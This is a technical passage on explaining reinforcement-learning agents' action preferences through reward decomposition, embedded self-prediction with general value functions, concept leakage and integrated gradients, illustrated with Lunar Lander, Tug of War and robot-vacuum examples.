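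The errors of drDQN and the network version of drSARSA fell almost to zero, and both learned the best policy. HRA's errors remained large, and it failed the task. In the cell directly below a treasure, the HRA agent repeatedly moved right into a wall until the episode ended. The chart of its values showed why its treasure estimates, which were about right, did not lead it up to the treasure: its gold estimates included extra gold for every action that did not end the episode. After hitting the wall, the agent could still go back for the gold according to its gold estimates, or go up according to its treasure estimates.

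drSARSA's values were close to the exact values for the greedy policy, even though they describe an agent that explores and exploration never fell below 10% in this experiment. This may not hold in tasks where a single random step does more harm.

CliffWorld was also an easy test for the networks, which received the agent's position in the grid directly and had no hidden layers. In larger environments nobody can calculate the exact values, but an engineer can still run the trained agent, add up the rewards of each type and compare them with the predictions. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, did this for a lander that could already land safely. Most of its predictions matched the rewards, but its prediction for the landing bonus was wrong near the end of each episode. The simulator gave the bonus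 many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations did not change in between, so they did not show how soon the bonus would arrive. When the researchers added an observation of how long the craft had been still, the prediction improved markedly.

### The shaping rewards in Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues split the Lunar Lander reward into eight types. Four are the crash penalty, the landing bonus and the penalties for fuel use by the main and side engines. The other four are *shaping rewards*, extra rewards that guide the agent while it learns. They are based on the craft's angle, leg contact with the ground, distance from the pad and velocity.

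The researchers' drDQN and drSARSA agents landed safely and consistently. To the researchers' surprise, shaping rewards almost entirely determined the agents' preferences. In a typical case near the landing pad, they thought the crash penalty should matter most in the choice between firing the main engine and doing nothing, but the velocity and distance rewards dominated. MacGlashan and colleagues later found something similar with a different kind of agent. The shaping rewards for position, angle and velocity kept a large influence throughout training, which they took as a sign of "possible overreliance".

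However, a small crash bar is weaker evidence than it seems. Each score assumes one action followed by the agent's usual policy, and a good lander corrects most mistakes on the next step. Suppose doing nothing for one step raises the chance of a crash from 1% to 1.5%. With a crash penalty of 100, the crash bar is only about 0.5. The penalty may have been essential in teaching the agent to land, but it adds little to the difference in score between two actions if the agent would almost certainly land after either.

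The size of a shaping bar also depends on the formula for the shaping reward. In *potential-based* shaping, the designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. A step from s to s′ earns

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's own discount factor. van Seijen and colleagues cite a result from 1999 that shaping of this kind leaves the best policy unchanged. It also makes the shaping bar exactly zero. Starting from s₀, the total discounted shaping reward is

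(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, and later potentials cancel in the same way. If the potential is zero when the episode ends, or if the episode never ends and the potentials stay bounded, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends on the current state but not on the action, so it adds the same amount to every score.

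Suppose a lander's potential is minus its distance from the pad, its distance is now 10 and the discount factor is 0.9. One action takes it to a distance of 8 and another to a distance of 9, and either way it reaches the pad on the next step. The first action earns 0.9 × (−8) + 10 = 2.8 in shaping reward immediately, and the second earns 1.9. The next step earns 8 after the first action and 9 after the second, which discounting reduces to 7.2 and 8.1, so the total is 10 in both cases. If a designer builds the potential from several parts, such as distance and speed, each part cancels the same way and has its own bar of zero.

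The bars in Lunar Lander were large, so something in this argument did not apply. Juozapaitis and colleagues do not give the simulator's shaping formula, and readers cannot work it out from the charts alone. The shaping may not have been potential-based, or it may have used a different discount factor from the agent's. For example, if a step earns Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which uses a discount factor of 1, the two actions in the example are worth 9.2 and 9.1, leaving a bar of 0.1. In general, this formula leaves a bar equal to 1 − γ times the difference in discounted future potential. Episodes may also have ended in states with different potentials, or the learned estimates may have been inaccurate. Only some of these causes change which policy is best, so an engineer should find out which one applies before concluding that an agent relies too much on its shaping rewards.

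Splitting the reward also revealed errors that a single score would have hidden. Juozapaitis and colleagues noticed that their HRA agent had huge positive estimates for reward types they regarded as pure penalties. They traced this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights. Early in training, Adam's updates accidentally produced some small positive estimates, and the error grew because the learning rule then used these estimates in its targets.

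MacGlashan and colleagues found the same kind of error on a smaller scale. Once their agent had learned to land, its prediction for the crash penalty fluctuated around zero, although a penalty can never be positive. Forcing the prediction to stay at or below zero did not improve the agent's landings, but it made the predictions easier to interpret. This constraint works only for reward types that can never be positive, such as penalties for fuel use and crashes. It would be wrong for a velocity reward that depends on the change in speed, because the agent would earn positive reward by slowing down.

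### When a separate actor chooses

The three rules in CliffWorld belong to agents that choose the action with the highest score. In an actor–critic agent, the critic learns the scores and the actor chooses the action. MacGlashan and colleagues showed how to split the critic in a wide range of these agents by giving it one output for each reward type and training each output on its own reward. They add the outputs together to train the actor.

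They applied this to soft actor–critic (SAC), a popular method for continuous actions such as how hard to fire an engine. SAC also gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices random, which encourages exploration. Their version, SAC-D, treats the bonus as one more reward type. An explanation of SAC-D's scores needs a bar for this bonus, or the contributions will not add up to the gap.

SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their scores, because learned scores tend to be too high. Splitting the reward complicates this step. Suppose one critic predicts +10 for landing and −2 for fuel, a total of 8, and the other predicts +7 and −1, a total of 6. Taking the lower prediction for each type gives +7 and −2, a total of 5, which neither critic predicted. MacGlashan and colleagues found that this version performed significantly worse than SAC. SAC-D instead takes both predictions from the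 critic with the lower total, here +7 and −1. It slightly outperformed SAC on average across eight environments when it also used a method for handling conflicts between the outputs during training.

The bars for an actor-critic agent divide up the critic's scores, but the actor may not choose the action that the critic scores highest. If the critic scores another action above the actor's choice, the bars explain only the critic's preference. A simple precaution is to check that the critic scores the chosen action above the alternative before presenting the bars as reasons for the choice. MacGlashan and colleagues add that the link between scores and choices is even weaker in methods that train the actor on the rewards it actually received.

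When actions are continuous, there is no short list of alternatives to compare, so MacGlashan and colleagues measure each reward type's *influence*. They calculate the direction in which the critic's total would push the actor's chosen action, remove one reward type, and measure how much the push changes. A large reward type has no influence if it is the same for every nearby action, just as its bar in an RDX would be zero. Because influence has no sign, two types that push equally hard in opposite directions get equal influence. Influences therefore do not add up to a preference gap and are not a sound explanation.

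They were still useful for diagnosis. In a simulation of a two-legged robot on difficult ground, the penalty for falling had the most influence early in training, and many agents stood still. MacGlashan and colleagues reduced the penalty's weight to 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1, and the agents made significantly more progress early on.

When an agent uses weights like these, a type's contribution is its difference multiplied by its current weight. The bars are not a reliable guide to what a retrained agent would do under other weights, because the predictions assume the current policy and training with new weights would change that policy.

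### Recent uses

The method has spread especially in robotics, often for its original purpose of faster learning. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) describes a successor to HRA that handles continuous actions and adjusts the weights of the reward types as it learns. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) trains real robots with a critic that has one output for the task and one for grasping. It combines the two outputs with an adjustable weight to train the actors. Splitting the critic makes each prediction simpler and less sensitive to real-world noise. Engineers who build robots this way already have the numbers for a chart of reward types. Before presenting the chart as an explanation, they would need to check which future actions each output assumes.

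The 2026 survey *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* presents drQ as a way to explain agents that manage wireless networks. Lu and colleagues think that reward types alone give too little insight because they do not show which parts of the state led to the predictions, so they extend the method to identify those parts.

If the reward code returns only a total, engineers can still use the method by having a language model split the code into parts, as in *TalkToAgent*. They can check the split by running the old and new code on the same states and comparing the totals. They have to read the code to check the names of the parts, since the totals do not depend on the names.

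## Building the agent's values from predictions of its own future

Splitting the reward by type doesn't explain a preference when there is only one type. In Tug of War, the strategy game that Lin and colleagues built, the agent receives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so a chart of reward types would have a single bar equal to the whole preference gap. A human player would explain a choice by what is likely to happen before the game ends, such as how much damage each base will take. Lin and colleagues designed the *embedded self-prediction* (ESP) model so that an agent calculates its scores from predictions of such events.

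### From features to a score

The designer first chooses features that describe what happens at each step. For the vacuum cleaner, one feature could be 1 when it finishes the kitchen and 0 otherwise, and another could be 1 when it gets stranded.

The agent then learns a *general value function* (GVF) for each feature. A GVF has the same definition as an action value, but with the feature in place of the reward:

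Q_F(s,a) = E[F₁ + γF₂ + … | start in state s, take action a, then follow the agent's greedy policy]

Here F₁ and F₂ are the feature's values at successive steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, cleaning first has a GVF of 1 for the kitchen and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for stranding. Docking first has a GVF of 0.9 for the kitchen and 0 for stranding. The model's name includes "self-prediction" because these numbers are predictions of the results of the agent's own behaviour.

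Finally, a *combining function* Ĉ turns the predictions into the score:

Q̂(s,a) = Ĉ(Q̂_F(s,a))

For the vacuum cleaner, 4 times the kitchen prediction minus 10 times the stranding prediction gives the familiar scores of 2.2 and 3.6. Splitting the reward into types is the special case in which the features are the reward types and the combining function adds them up. Otherwise the agent has to learn the combining function. Lin and colleagues use a neural network, because the effect of one prediction can depend on the others. (Dividing the output of such a network among its inputs takes a method like integrated gradients.)

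The state affects the score only through the predictions, so two actions with the same predictions always get the same score. This isn't guaranteed for an ordinary agent with GVFs trained beside it. The robot vacuum that avoids cleaning at night could have an accurate GVF for its remaining charge, even though charge doesn't affect its scores.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) uses GVFs of this separate kind. For a finished policy, its method predicts the expected outcomes at each future step up to a fixed horizon, and compares two actions by subtracting one action's predictions from the other's. This shows what each action leads to and when, but the agent may have scored the actions on some other basis.

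### Two updates that stay separate

Lin and colleagues train the model with *ESP-DQN*, a variant of DQN. The agent usually takes its highest-scoring action and sometimes a random one. It stores the state, action, reward, feature values and next state at every step, and learns from random batches of these records. Like DQN, ESP-DQN keeps an older copy of its networks, the *target network*, so that the learning targets do not shift with every update.

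For each record, the target network picks the best next action a′ in the next state s′. The agent then makes two updates, in which a prime marks the target network's estimates:

- The GVF estimate Q̂_F(s,a) moves towards F + γQ̂′_F(s′,a′).
- The score Q̂(s,a) moves towards r + βQ̂′(s′,a′), where β is the discount factor for reward.

Both updates use the same next action, so the predictions and the score describe the same future. drQ has this property too.

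The two updates change different parts of the agent. In ESP-DQN, an error in the score adjusts only the combining function, which takes the predictions as fixed inputs. The GVFs learn only from the features. In an ordinary network, an error in the output adjusts every layer that helped produce it.

This separation prevents training from distorting predictions to make up for a missing feature. Suppose a designer subtracts 1 for cleaning at night but includes no feature for noise or time of day. Cleaning has the same expected outcomes for the kitchen and for stranding by day and by night, so accurate predictions are identical and the combining function has to give both cases the same score. If errors in the score could also adjust the GVFs, training could raise the stranding prediction by 0.1 at night. At −10 per stranding, this would lower the score by exactly 1. The robot would behave better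 and its explanations would still add up, but they would attribute the lower score to a higher risk of stranding when the actual risk had not changed.

ESP-DQN trains the stranding prediction only on actual strandings. The score stays wrong at night and the robot performs worse. The designer can notice this and fix it by adding the missing feature.

### Learning a circular definition

The predictions depend on the greedy policy, the policy depends on the scores, and the scores depend on the predictions, so learning might not converge. Lin and colleagues proved that it can converge for *ESP-Table*, a version that uses tables instead of networks and updates its target copies every K steps.

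Predictions can take any value, so ESP-Table sorts each list of predictions into one of a finite number of cells, for example by rounding. Each cell has one score. The main condition for convergence is *Bellman sufficiency*. If two state–action pairs fall in the same cell after the agent updates all its predictions by one step, they must also have the same updated score, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted best score in the next state. In other words, the features must not group situations that differ in value. The forgotten night penalty breaks this condition because cleaning by day and cleaning by night share a cell but have different values.

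Lin and colleagues also assume that a small enough change in the predictions never moves them to another cell. No rule with more than one cell can satisfy this everywhere, because even a tiny change can move predictions on a border into the next cell. But the proof uses the assumption only for predictions that the agent reaches while learning, so it still holds if those predictions stay away from the borders.

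The proof follows one interval of K steps, during which the target policy and target predictions do not change. Each learned prediction therefore settles near a fixed number and, once it is close enough, stays in one cell. Bellman sufficiency then ensures that all updates to that cell have the same average, so the cell's score settles too. Each interval thus carries out approximately one round of *value iteration*, which repeatedly replaces every score with the reward plus the discounted best next score. After enough accurate rounds, the greedy policy is optimal and stops changing, so the GVFs only have to predict the results of one fixed policy.

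The theorem assumes these conditions and the usual ones for Q-learning. It states that for any tolerance there is a finite K such that, with probability 1, the greedy policy converges to the optimal policy and every prediction ends up within the tolerance of its true value under that policy. As with drQ, an exact tie between optimal policies could leave the predictions with no single correct value.

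The theorem gives no practical value for K. The proof requires the error in each round to be less than (1 − β)²/(2β) times the smallest loss in value that any non-optimal policy causes in any state. With β = 0.99, the error must be less than about one twenty-thousandth of that loss.

Lin and colleagues leave open whether ESP-Table converges when K = 1, so that the targets change at every step, as in ordinary Q-learning. The predictions might then keep moving between cells while the agent is still learning the cells' scores. Their Lunar Lander and Cart Pole experiments are close to this case, since the target networks moved 0.05% of the way towards the current networks at every learning step. They held the targets fixed only in Tug of War, for 6,000 steps at a time. Even with fixed targets, the theorem does not cover neural networks.

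Bellman sufficiency also does not guarantee that the features are meaningful. A designer could give every state–action pair its own serial number, use that number as the only feature, and set the GVF discount factor to zero. Each pair would then have a different GVF value, so the condition would hold, but the combining function would be just a lookup table and its explanations would be meaningless.

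### Performance and accuracy in three games

Lin and colleagues chose most of their features from variables the games already provided. Some features describe how an episode ends, such as whether the lander comes down safely. Others accumulate during the episode, either as time spent in some region or as the total change in a quantity.

The Lunar Lander agent had eight basic features, including distance from the pad, velocity, tilt and engine use. One Cart Pole agent had eight features for whether the cart and pole were in a safe range, and another had 12, based mostly on changes in position, angle and speed. In Tug of War, two players buy buildings that produce soldiers in a top and a bottom lane, and each player defends one base per lane. One agent for this game had 17 features: the damage to each of the four bases from each of three types of soldier, which base ended up weakest, and whether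 the game reached its limit of 40 rounds. Another had 131 features, which also covered money, surviving soldiers and the damage each type of soldier did to the others.

They compared the ESP agent with two ordinary DQN agents, training each agent ten times from scratch. *DQN-full* had the same network shape as the ESP agent but learned only from the reward, without the features. *Vanilla DQN* connected the combining network directly to the game's observations.

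In Lunar Lander and Cart Pole, all the agents performed about equally well by the end and needed about the same amount of experience. In Tug of War, the ESP agents did as well as the ordinary agents or better. The 17-feature agent consistently approached a 100% win rate against its training opponent and was more stable than the 131-feature agent. DQN-full consistently failed to learn when its middle layer had only 17 numbers, and Lin and colleagues suspect the narrow layer was the cause. The ESP agent had an equally narrow layer, but learning to predict damage probably gave it useful guidance long before the game ended.

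Using the predictions did not reduce performance in the three games. This is not evidence that an ESP agent learns better in general, because the ESP agent received information during training that the ordinary agents did not.

Lin and colleagues tested the accuracy of the predictions separately. At successive points in training, they ran the current agent to collect test states. From each state they simulated every action, followed by the agent's greedy policy, and measured how much of each feature accumulated. The squared difference between these measurements and the GVF predictions was small by the end of training in all three games. In Cart Pole the error started low, because the early policy always failed within moments and its future was easy to predict, then rose sharply before falling.

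An average error hides some problems. When two actions differ by less than the error, the sign of a bar is unreliable. The test states also came from the agent's own play, so they provide little evidence of how accurate the predictions are in situations it rarely reaches. The 131-feature agent sometimes predicted a negative number of surviving soldiers. Lin and colleagues suggest changing the network's output so that it cannot go below zero, but this would not make the other predictions more accurate.

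Without a careful label, even an accurate GVF prediction can be mistaken for a probability, because it discounts future events. The lander's GVFs used a discount factor of 0.99. If the craft is certain to land safely in 100 steps, its landing prediction is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, although the probability of a safe landing is 1. In Tug of War, the discount factor was 0.9999 and a game lasted at most 40 decisions, so the prediction and the probability are almost the same.

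### Explanations that exposed mistakes

Many of the explanations matched common sense. The falling lander preferred the main engine to the left engine mainly because of velocity and landing, and to doing nothing mainly because of velocity. In one Tug of War game, the agent bought soldiers for the top lane. It predicted that enemy soldiers would do 80% damage to its top base if it bought in the bottom lane instead, and almost none if it bought in the top lane. That difference contributed most to its preference.

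Explanations of bad choices are a better test of the method, since a system that only produced sensible-sounding reasons would hide the mistakes. For example, one Cart Pole agent pushed left near both edges of the track. Near the right edge, the largest contribution came from the danger of that edge, but near the left edge it came from the angle of the pole. The danger of the nearby edge should have been the main reason in both states. The agent had presumably spent little time near the left edge in training, and Lin and colleagues concluded that it needed more practice there.

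The Tug of War agent that bought one building and lost its bottom base could have bought six. The contributions counted the better defence in favour of six buildings, but the expected damage in the top lane outweighed it and favoured saving the money. In another game, the agent's top base was down to about 35% of its health. The agent bought buildings to attack in the bottom lane and lost the top base two rounds later, although its predictions correctly showed that defending would reduce the damage. Both losses were to opponents the agent had not met in training, where it had played only one fixed opponent. Lin and colleagues found that during training it had never lost to an attack like the one on its bottom base.

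The researchers could already see that these choices were bad, so the explanations helped them diagnose known mistakes. Finding an unknown mistake is harder, because someone first has to pick the right state and pair of actions.

An ESP explanation also narrows down what needs repair. If the predicted damage in the top lane was too high, the GVFs need more training; if it was accurate, the combining function gave it too much weight. Simulating the game from that state would show which part was wrong. But the explanation does not explain the predictions themselves. *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability* points out that a GVF's definition makes clear what it predicts, but when a neural network produces the number, nobody can read off why it is high or low.

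### What the method costs

An ESP agent needs features designed by hand. Lin and colleagues argue that such features are often available or easy to get from experts, and that the alternative, highlighting parts of an image, leaves too much to the viewer's interpretation. Their argument is convincing for a simulator with labelled variables, but less so for a robot with only a camera, where someone would also have to measure every feature during training.

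*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) presents an algorithm that automates part of this work for agents that choose actions from named *concepts*, which are yes-or-no facts about the current state. It is designed to select a small set from a list of candidates so that states with the same concepts also have similar action values, a goal close to Bellman sufficiency. In one example, an agent is on a ring of four squares, and squares 1 and 3 give a reward of 1 per step. The agent can get 9.5 if its only concept is whether the square's number is even, but 9.1 if its only concept is whether it is on square 3. In experiments, the algorithm recovered hand-chosen sets and performed as well or better. People or a language model must still supply the candidates.

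These concepts cannot replace GVFs in explaining why the agent prefers one action to another, because they describe the current state and so are the same for every action the agent could take there.

An engineer also cannot add ESP to a finished agent, because the model explains an agent only if it has produced that agent's scores from the start. The engineer has to retrain or replace the existing agent, and the new agent may have different preferences.

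Lin and colleagues did not test their explanations on users, leaving this to future work. There is some evidence that people benefit from seeing an agent's predictions. *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability* reviews studies of prosthetic limbs and other devices in which a person and a learning machine share control. People distrusted the machines when they could not see the predictions behind the machines' actions. In one study, users of a robotic third arm positioned it more precisely when vibrations on their skin conveyed its predictions of motor torque. But coordinating with a machine from moment to moment is a different task from finding a flaw in a chart of contributions. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation that builds concepts into agents' models of their surroundings, says the most pressing need is still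 to study how useful such concepts are to people.

Some recent agents depend on concepts that have no names. *Prism* (2026) describes an agent for the board game Go that assigns every position to one of a set of numbered concepts and uses that concept to choose its move. In 500 positions, the researchers replaced the assigned concept with each of five others, and the move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 trials, which is good evidence that the concepts affect the agent's choices. When they replaced the agent's moves with random ones whenever concept 16 was active, its win rate against a standard Go program fell from 100% to 51.8%. Although the concept matters, a player learns little from its number about why the agent made a move.

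### When a named number carries something else

ESP-DQN does not use errors in the score to train the GVFs, but a GVF's prediction may still carry information beyond what its name describes. The best evidence comes from *concept bottleneck models*. These networks first predict named concepts from an input, such as the colour of a bird's wings in a photo, and then use only those concepts to predict an answer, such as the species. *Leakage* occurs when the number predicted for a concept also carries other information that helps predict the answer.

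*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) compares three ways to train the two parts. In joint training, errors in the answer adjust both parts. In sequential training, the first part learns the concepts alone, and the second part then learns from the first part's predictions. In independent training, the second part learns from the true concepts. ESP-DQN most resembles sequential training, except that both parts learn at the same time.

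*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found leakage in jointly trained models, which predicted the answer from a single concept better than that concept should have allowed. Sequentially trained models did about as well as a model given the true concept, which suggested that sequential training prevented this leakage.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential training does not prevent leakage. They trained a network to recognise handwritten fours and fives, using images that contained neither digit. A second network then had to tell from the first network's two outputs whether each digit was odd or even. The correct answer to "is it a four?" and "is it a five?" was always no, so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The outputs were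 probabilities, and an image that looks slightly more like a four gets a slightly higher one, so these small differences contained some information about which digit it was. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) nevertheless calls sequential training a "zero-leakage protocol".

GVF predictions are also continuous inputs to a flexible network, so the same thing could happen in an ESP agent even if its predictions were accurate. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's battery drains slightly faster in the cold, so that its stranding prediction for cleaning is 0.181 by day and 0.183 by night. The combining function could learn to treat 0.183 as a sign of night and subtract the forgotten noise penalty of 1. The stranding bar would then include a penalty for noise, even though the predictions were correct and the explanation added up. One clue would be that a 0.002 difference in stranding risk changed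 the score by about 1, when the change should be 0.02.

There is little direct evidence on how much leakage occurs in reinforcement learning. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) trained teams of agents in a cooking game to choose actions from predicted concepts. Joint training earned about as much reward as training in which the task's errors could not alter the concepts, so distorting the concepts did not seem to help the jointly trained agents much. Performance fell very slightly when the researchers intervened on the concepts, which indicates some leakage.

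Missing concepts make leakage worse. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent concepts, in which the answer was yes if at least two were true. They gave a jointly trained model only two of the concepts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.999, while a network that received the true values of those two concepts scored 0.875. Adding an unnamed output for the missing concept did not prevent leakage into the named ones. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, removed concepts from several datasets and measured more leakage in 14 of 15 kinds of model. They also found pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy on both the concepts and the answers but very different amounts of leakage. A low GVF error is therefore necessary but not sufficient for trusting the labels on an ESP chart. However,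 these tests of missing concepts used joint training, and ESP-DQN blocks the most direct route for leakage in jointly trained models.

Researchers disagree about whether to eliminate leakage. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a training penalty for any information in a concept's number beyond the concept itself. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be inaccurate. He considers leakage benign if the model stays accurate and its answers still improve when a person corrects its concepts, and he proposes two conditions for benign leakage. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove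 that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions and still get much worse when someone corrects a concept. Training a model to do well after a person corrects every concept did not reliably prevent harm when the person corrected only some, which is more likely in practice.

Leakage that is benign by Espinosa Zarlenga's standard could still make an explanation of a preference misleading. The noise penalty inside the stranding bar makes the robot's scores more accurate, but it would lead the owner to replace a battery that works. An engineer can check for this by rounding the predictions, or replacing them with averages from simulation, and seeing whether the agent's preference changes. If a change too small to matter to the owner reverses the preference, the bars' labels don't describe the real reasons for it.

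## Dividing a non-linear preference among features

When an ESP agent's combining function is a neural network, the effect of one prediction on an action's score can depend on another prediction. Suppose a robot vacuum predicts how many rooms a plan will clean, x, and how thoroughly it will clean them, y. Its combining function is C(x,y) = xy. Plan a cleans four rooms quickly, so its predictions are (4, 1). Plan b cleans one room more thoroughly, so its predictions are (1, 2). The scores are 4 and 2, so the robot prefers a by 2.

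No fixed weights can explain all of this robot's preferences. One more point of thoroughness adds 4 to the score of a four-room plan but only 1 to that of a one-room plan, so the weight for thoroughness has to change from one comparison to the next.

Using the slopes of C at either plan as weights gives contributions that do not add up to 2, the difference in C between the plans, because the slopes change from one plan to the other. For a product, the slope is y in the direction of x and x in the direction of y, so the weights at the chosen plan, a, are 1 and 4. Plan a has three more rooms than b and one point less thoroughness, so the contributions are 3 and −4. They add up to −1, as if the robot preferred b. The slopes at plan b are 2 and 1, which give a total of 5.

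### Averaging the slopes

Integrated gradients uses the average of each slope along the straight line between two points. Sundararajan and colleagues designed it to explain a network's output for one input relative to a baseline, such as a black image. Lin and colleagues apply it to action preferences by making the rejected action the baseline. If a and b stand for the two actions' lists of predictions, the weight of feature i is

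W_i = ∫₀¹ ∂C/∂x_i (b + t(a − b)) dt

where t runs from 0 at the rejected action to 1 at the chosen one.

The path from b to a in the example is x = 1 + 3t and y = 2 − t. The slope for rooms is y, which falls steadily from 2 to 1 and averages 1.5. The slope for thoroughness is x, which rises steadily from 1 to 4 and averages 2.5. The contributions are 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 for rooms and −1 × 2.5 = −2.5 for thoroughness, which add up to the gap of 2.

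The fundamental theorem of calculus guarantees this. Let g(t) = C(b + t(a − b)) be the score at each point on the line, and let D_i be the difference between the actions on feature i. By the chain rule,

g′(t) = Σ_i D_i × ∂C/∂x_i

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the left side into g(1) − g(0), which is C(a) − C(b), the preference gap. Each D_i is constant, so the right side becomes Σ_i D_i W_i, the sum of the contributions. The contributions therefore add up to the preference gap, which makes the explanation sound. If C is linear, its slopes are constant and the method returns C's own weights.

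The proof needs C to have slopes at almost every point on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues required only that the function have slopes almost everywhere in the whole space. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that this is not enough, and credit the correction to Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*. The function max(x, y), for example, has a kink wherever x = y, so it has slopes almost everywhere in the plane but nowhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Most lines through an ordinary network only cross a few kinks, which does not affect the exact integral.

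Like taking square roots, taking logarithms of the scores keeps the robot's choices the same but changes the contributions. The logarithm of xy is log x + log y, so rooms would contribute log 4 − log 1 = 1.39 and thoroughness log 1 − log 2 = −0.69. Rooms would count exactly twice as much as thoroughness, instead of 1.8 times. The two features would also no longer interact, so whether one prediction changes the value of another depends on the scale chosen for the scores.

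### Why a straight line

The proof works for any smooth route from b to a, and different routes give different contributions. If the number of rooms changes first and thoroughness second, rooms contribute 3 × 2 = 6 and thoroughness −1 × 4 = −4. In the opposite order, rooms contribute 3 and thoroughness −1. The contributions add up to 2 in both orders.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line using axioms. Besides the exact sum, they require that two networks computing the same function get the same contributions, that a feature with no effect on the function gets zero, and that the contributions for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their separate contributions. They claimed that only *path methods*, which follow the slopes along some route, satisfy all four. They then added a symmetry requirement, that two features should get equal contributions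 if swapping them never changes the function and their values equal each other at the start and at the end. They presented a theorem that the straight line is the only single path that ensures this.

Both uniqueness claims were too strong. The first came from an economics theorem about sharing the cost of a project, which assumes that extra demand never lowers the cost and that nobody pays a negative share. But raising a feature can lower an agent's score. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the claim is false for neural networks, because a route that doubles back can satisfy the same axioms and still fall outside the family that the theorem describes. They repaired the claim by adding an axiom that, roughly, prohibits negative contributions when raising the features can never lower the function.

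Lundstrom and colleagues report that Lerma and Lucas found other single paths that are easy to construct and satisfy all the axioms, including symmetry. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) describes a path that adapts to the function being explained, preserves symmetry, and gives attributions that add up exactly to the total change. Averages over several paths can also qualify, as *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) notes. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged this last possibility and showed that the results can differ. For min(x,y), going from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the straight line attributes the whole change of 1 to x, while averaging over the two orders of changing the features attributes half to each. They called the choice between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

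The symmetry axiom also places no direct condition on the vacuum cleaner's comparison. Although swapping x and y never changes their product, the axiom doesn't directly apply because the two predictions have different values under each plan.

Two other arguments for the straight line fit action preferences better. One is that reversing the question should only reverse the signs. "Why b and not a?" follows the same line backwards and gives −4.5 and 2.5. If rooms always change first, "why a and not b?" gives 6 and −4, but "why b and not a?" gives −3 and 1.

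The other concerns the points along the way. If the robot chose plan a with probability t and plan b otherwise, and then followed its usual policy, its expected rooms and thoroughness would be the point at t on the straight line. The rooms-first route, by contrast, passes through (4, 2), a thorough clean of four rooms, which neither plan offers and may be impossible. Even on the straight line, training may never have included predictions like those in the middle, in which case the combining function's slopes there are little more than guesses.

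Agreement between methods is weak evidence that the contributions are right. The straight line and the average of the two orders both give 4.5 and −2.5 for this robot, but they share most of their axioms, and *Feature Attribution from First Principles* shows that such axioms tend to produce similar attributions.

### Explanations that do not chain

Suppose there is also a plan c that gives one room a quick clean, with predictions (1, 1) and a score of 1. The robot prefers a to b by 2 and b to c by 1, so it prefers a to c by 3. The gaps chain, but the contributions do not:

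| Comparison | Rooms | Thoroughness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 4.5 | −2.5 | 2 |
| b against c | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a against c, through b | 4.5 | −1.5 | 3 |
| a against c, directly | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Both explanations of a against c are sound. The direct one attributes none of the preference to thoroughness, which makes sense because the two plans are equally thorough. The one through b counts thoroughness against a. The two explanations differ by 1.5, the area of the triangle formed by the three points, because for this function the value of an extra unit of one feature changes by 1 for every unit of the other. A smooth score chains for every set of actions only if it is a sum of separate functions of each feature, as the logarithm of xy is.

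The weights (1, 1) happen to fit all three comparisons and would let a reader combine two charts to get the third. But they fail once the robot can choose (4, 2), which scores 4 points more than plan a, while the weights predict a difference of only 1. A reader therefore can't rely on subtracting one chart from another, and explaining why the robot prefers a to c requires a separate chart for that pair.

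An engineer could make the explanations chain by measuring every action against one common baseline and subtracting the results. The differences would still add up to the exact gap in score, but the baseline can distort the reasons. With (0, 0) as the baseline, integrated gradients gives plan a 2 for rooms and 2 for thoroughness, and gives plan b 1 for each. Subtracting leaves 1 for rooms and 1 for thoroughness, so plan a gets credit for thoroughness although it is the less thorough plan. This cannot happen when the rejected action is the baseline and more thoroughness always raises the score.

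The choice of baseline also affects explanations of single outputs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared baselines on 500 images. On a standard test of how well an explanation picks out the important pixels, integrated gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero baseline image and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the original.

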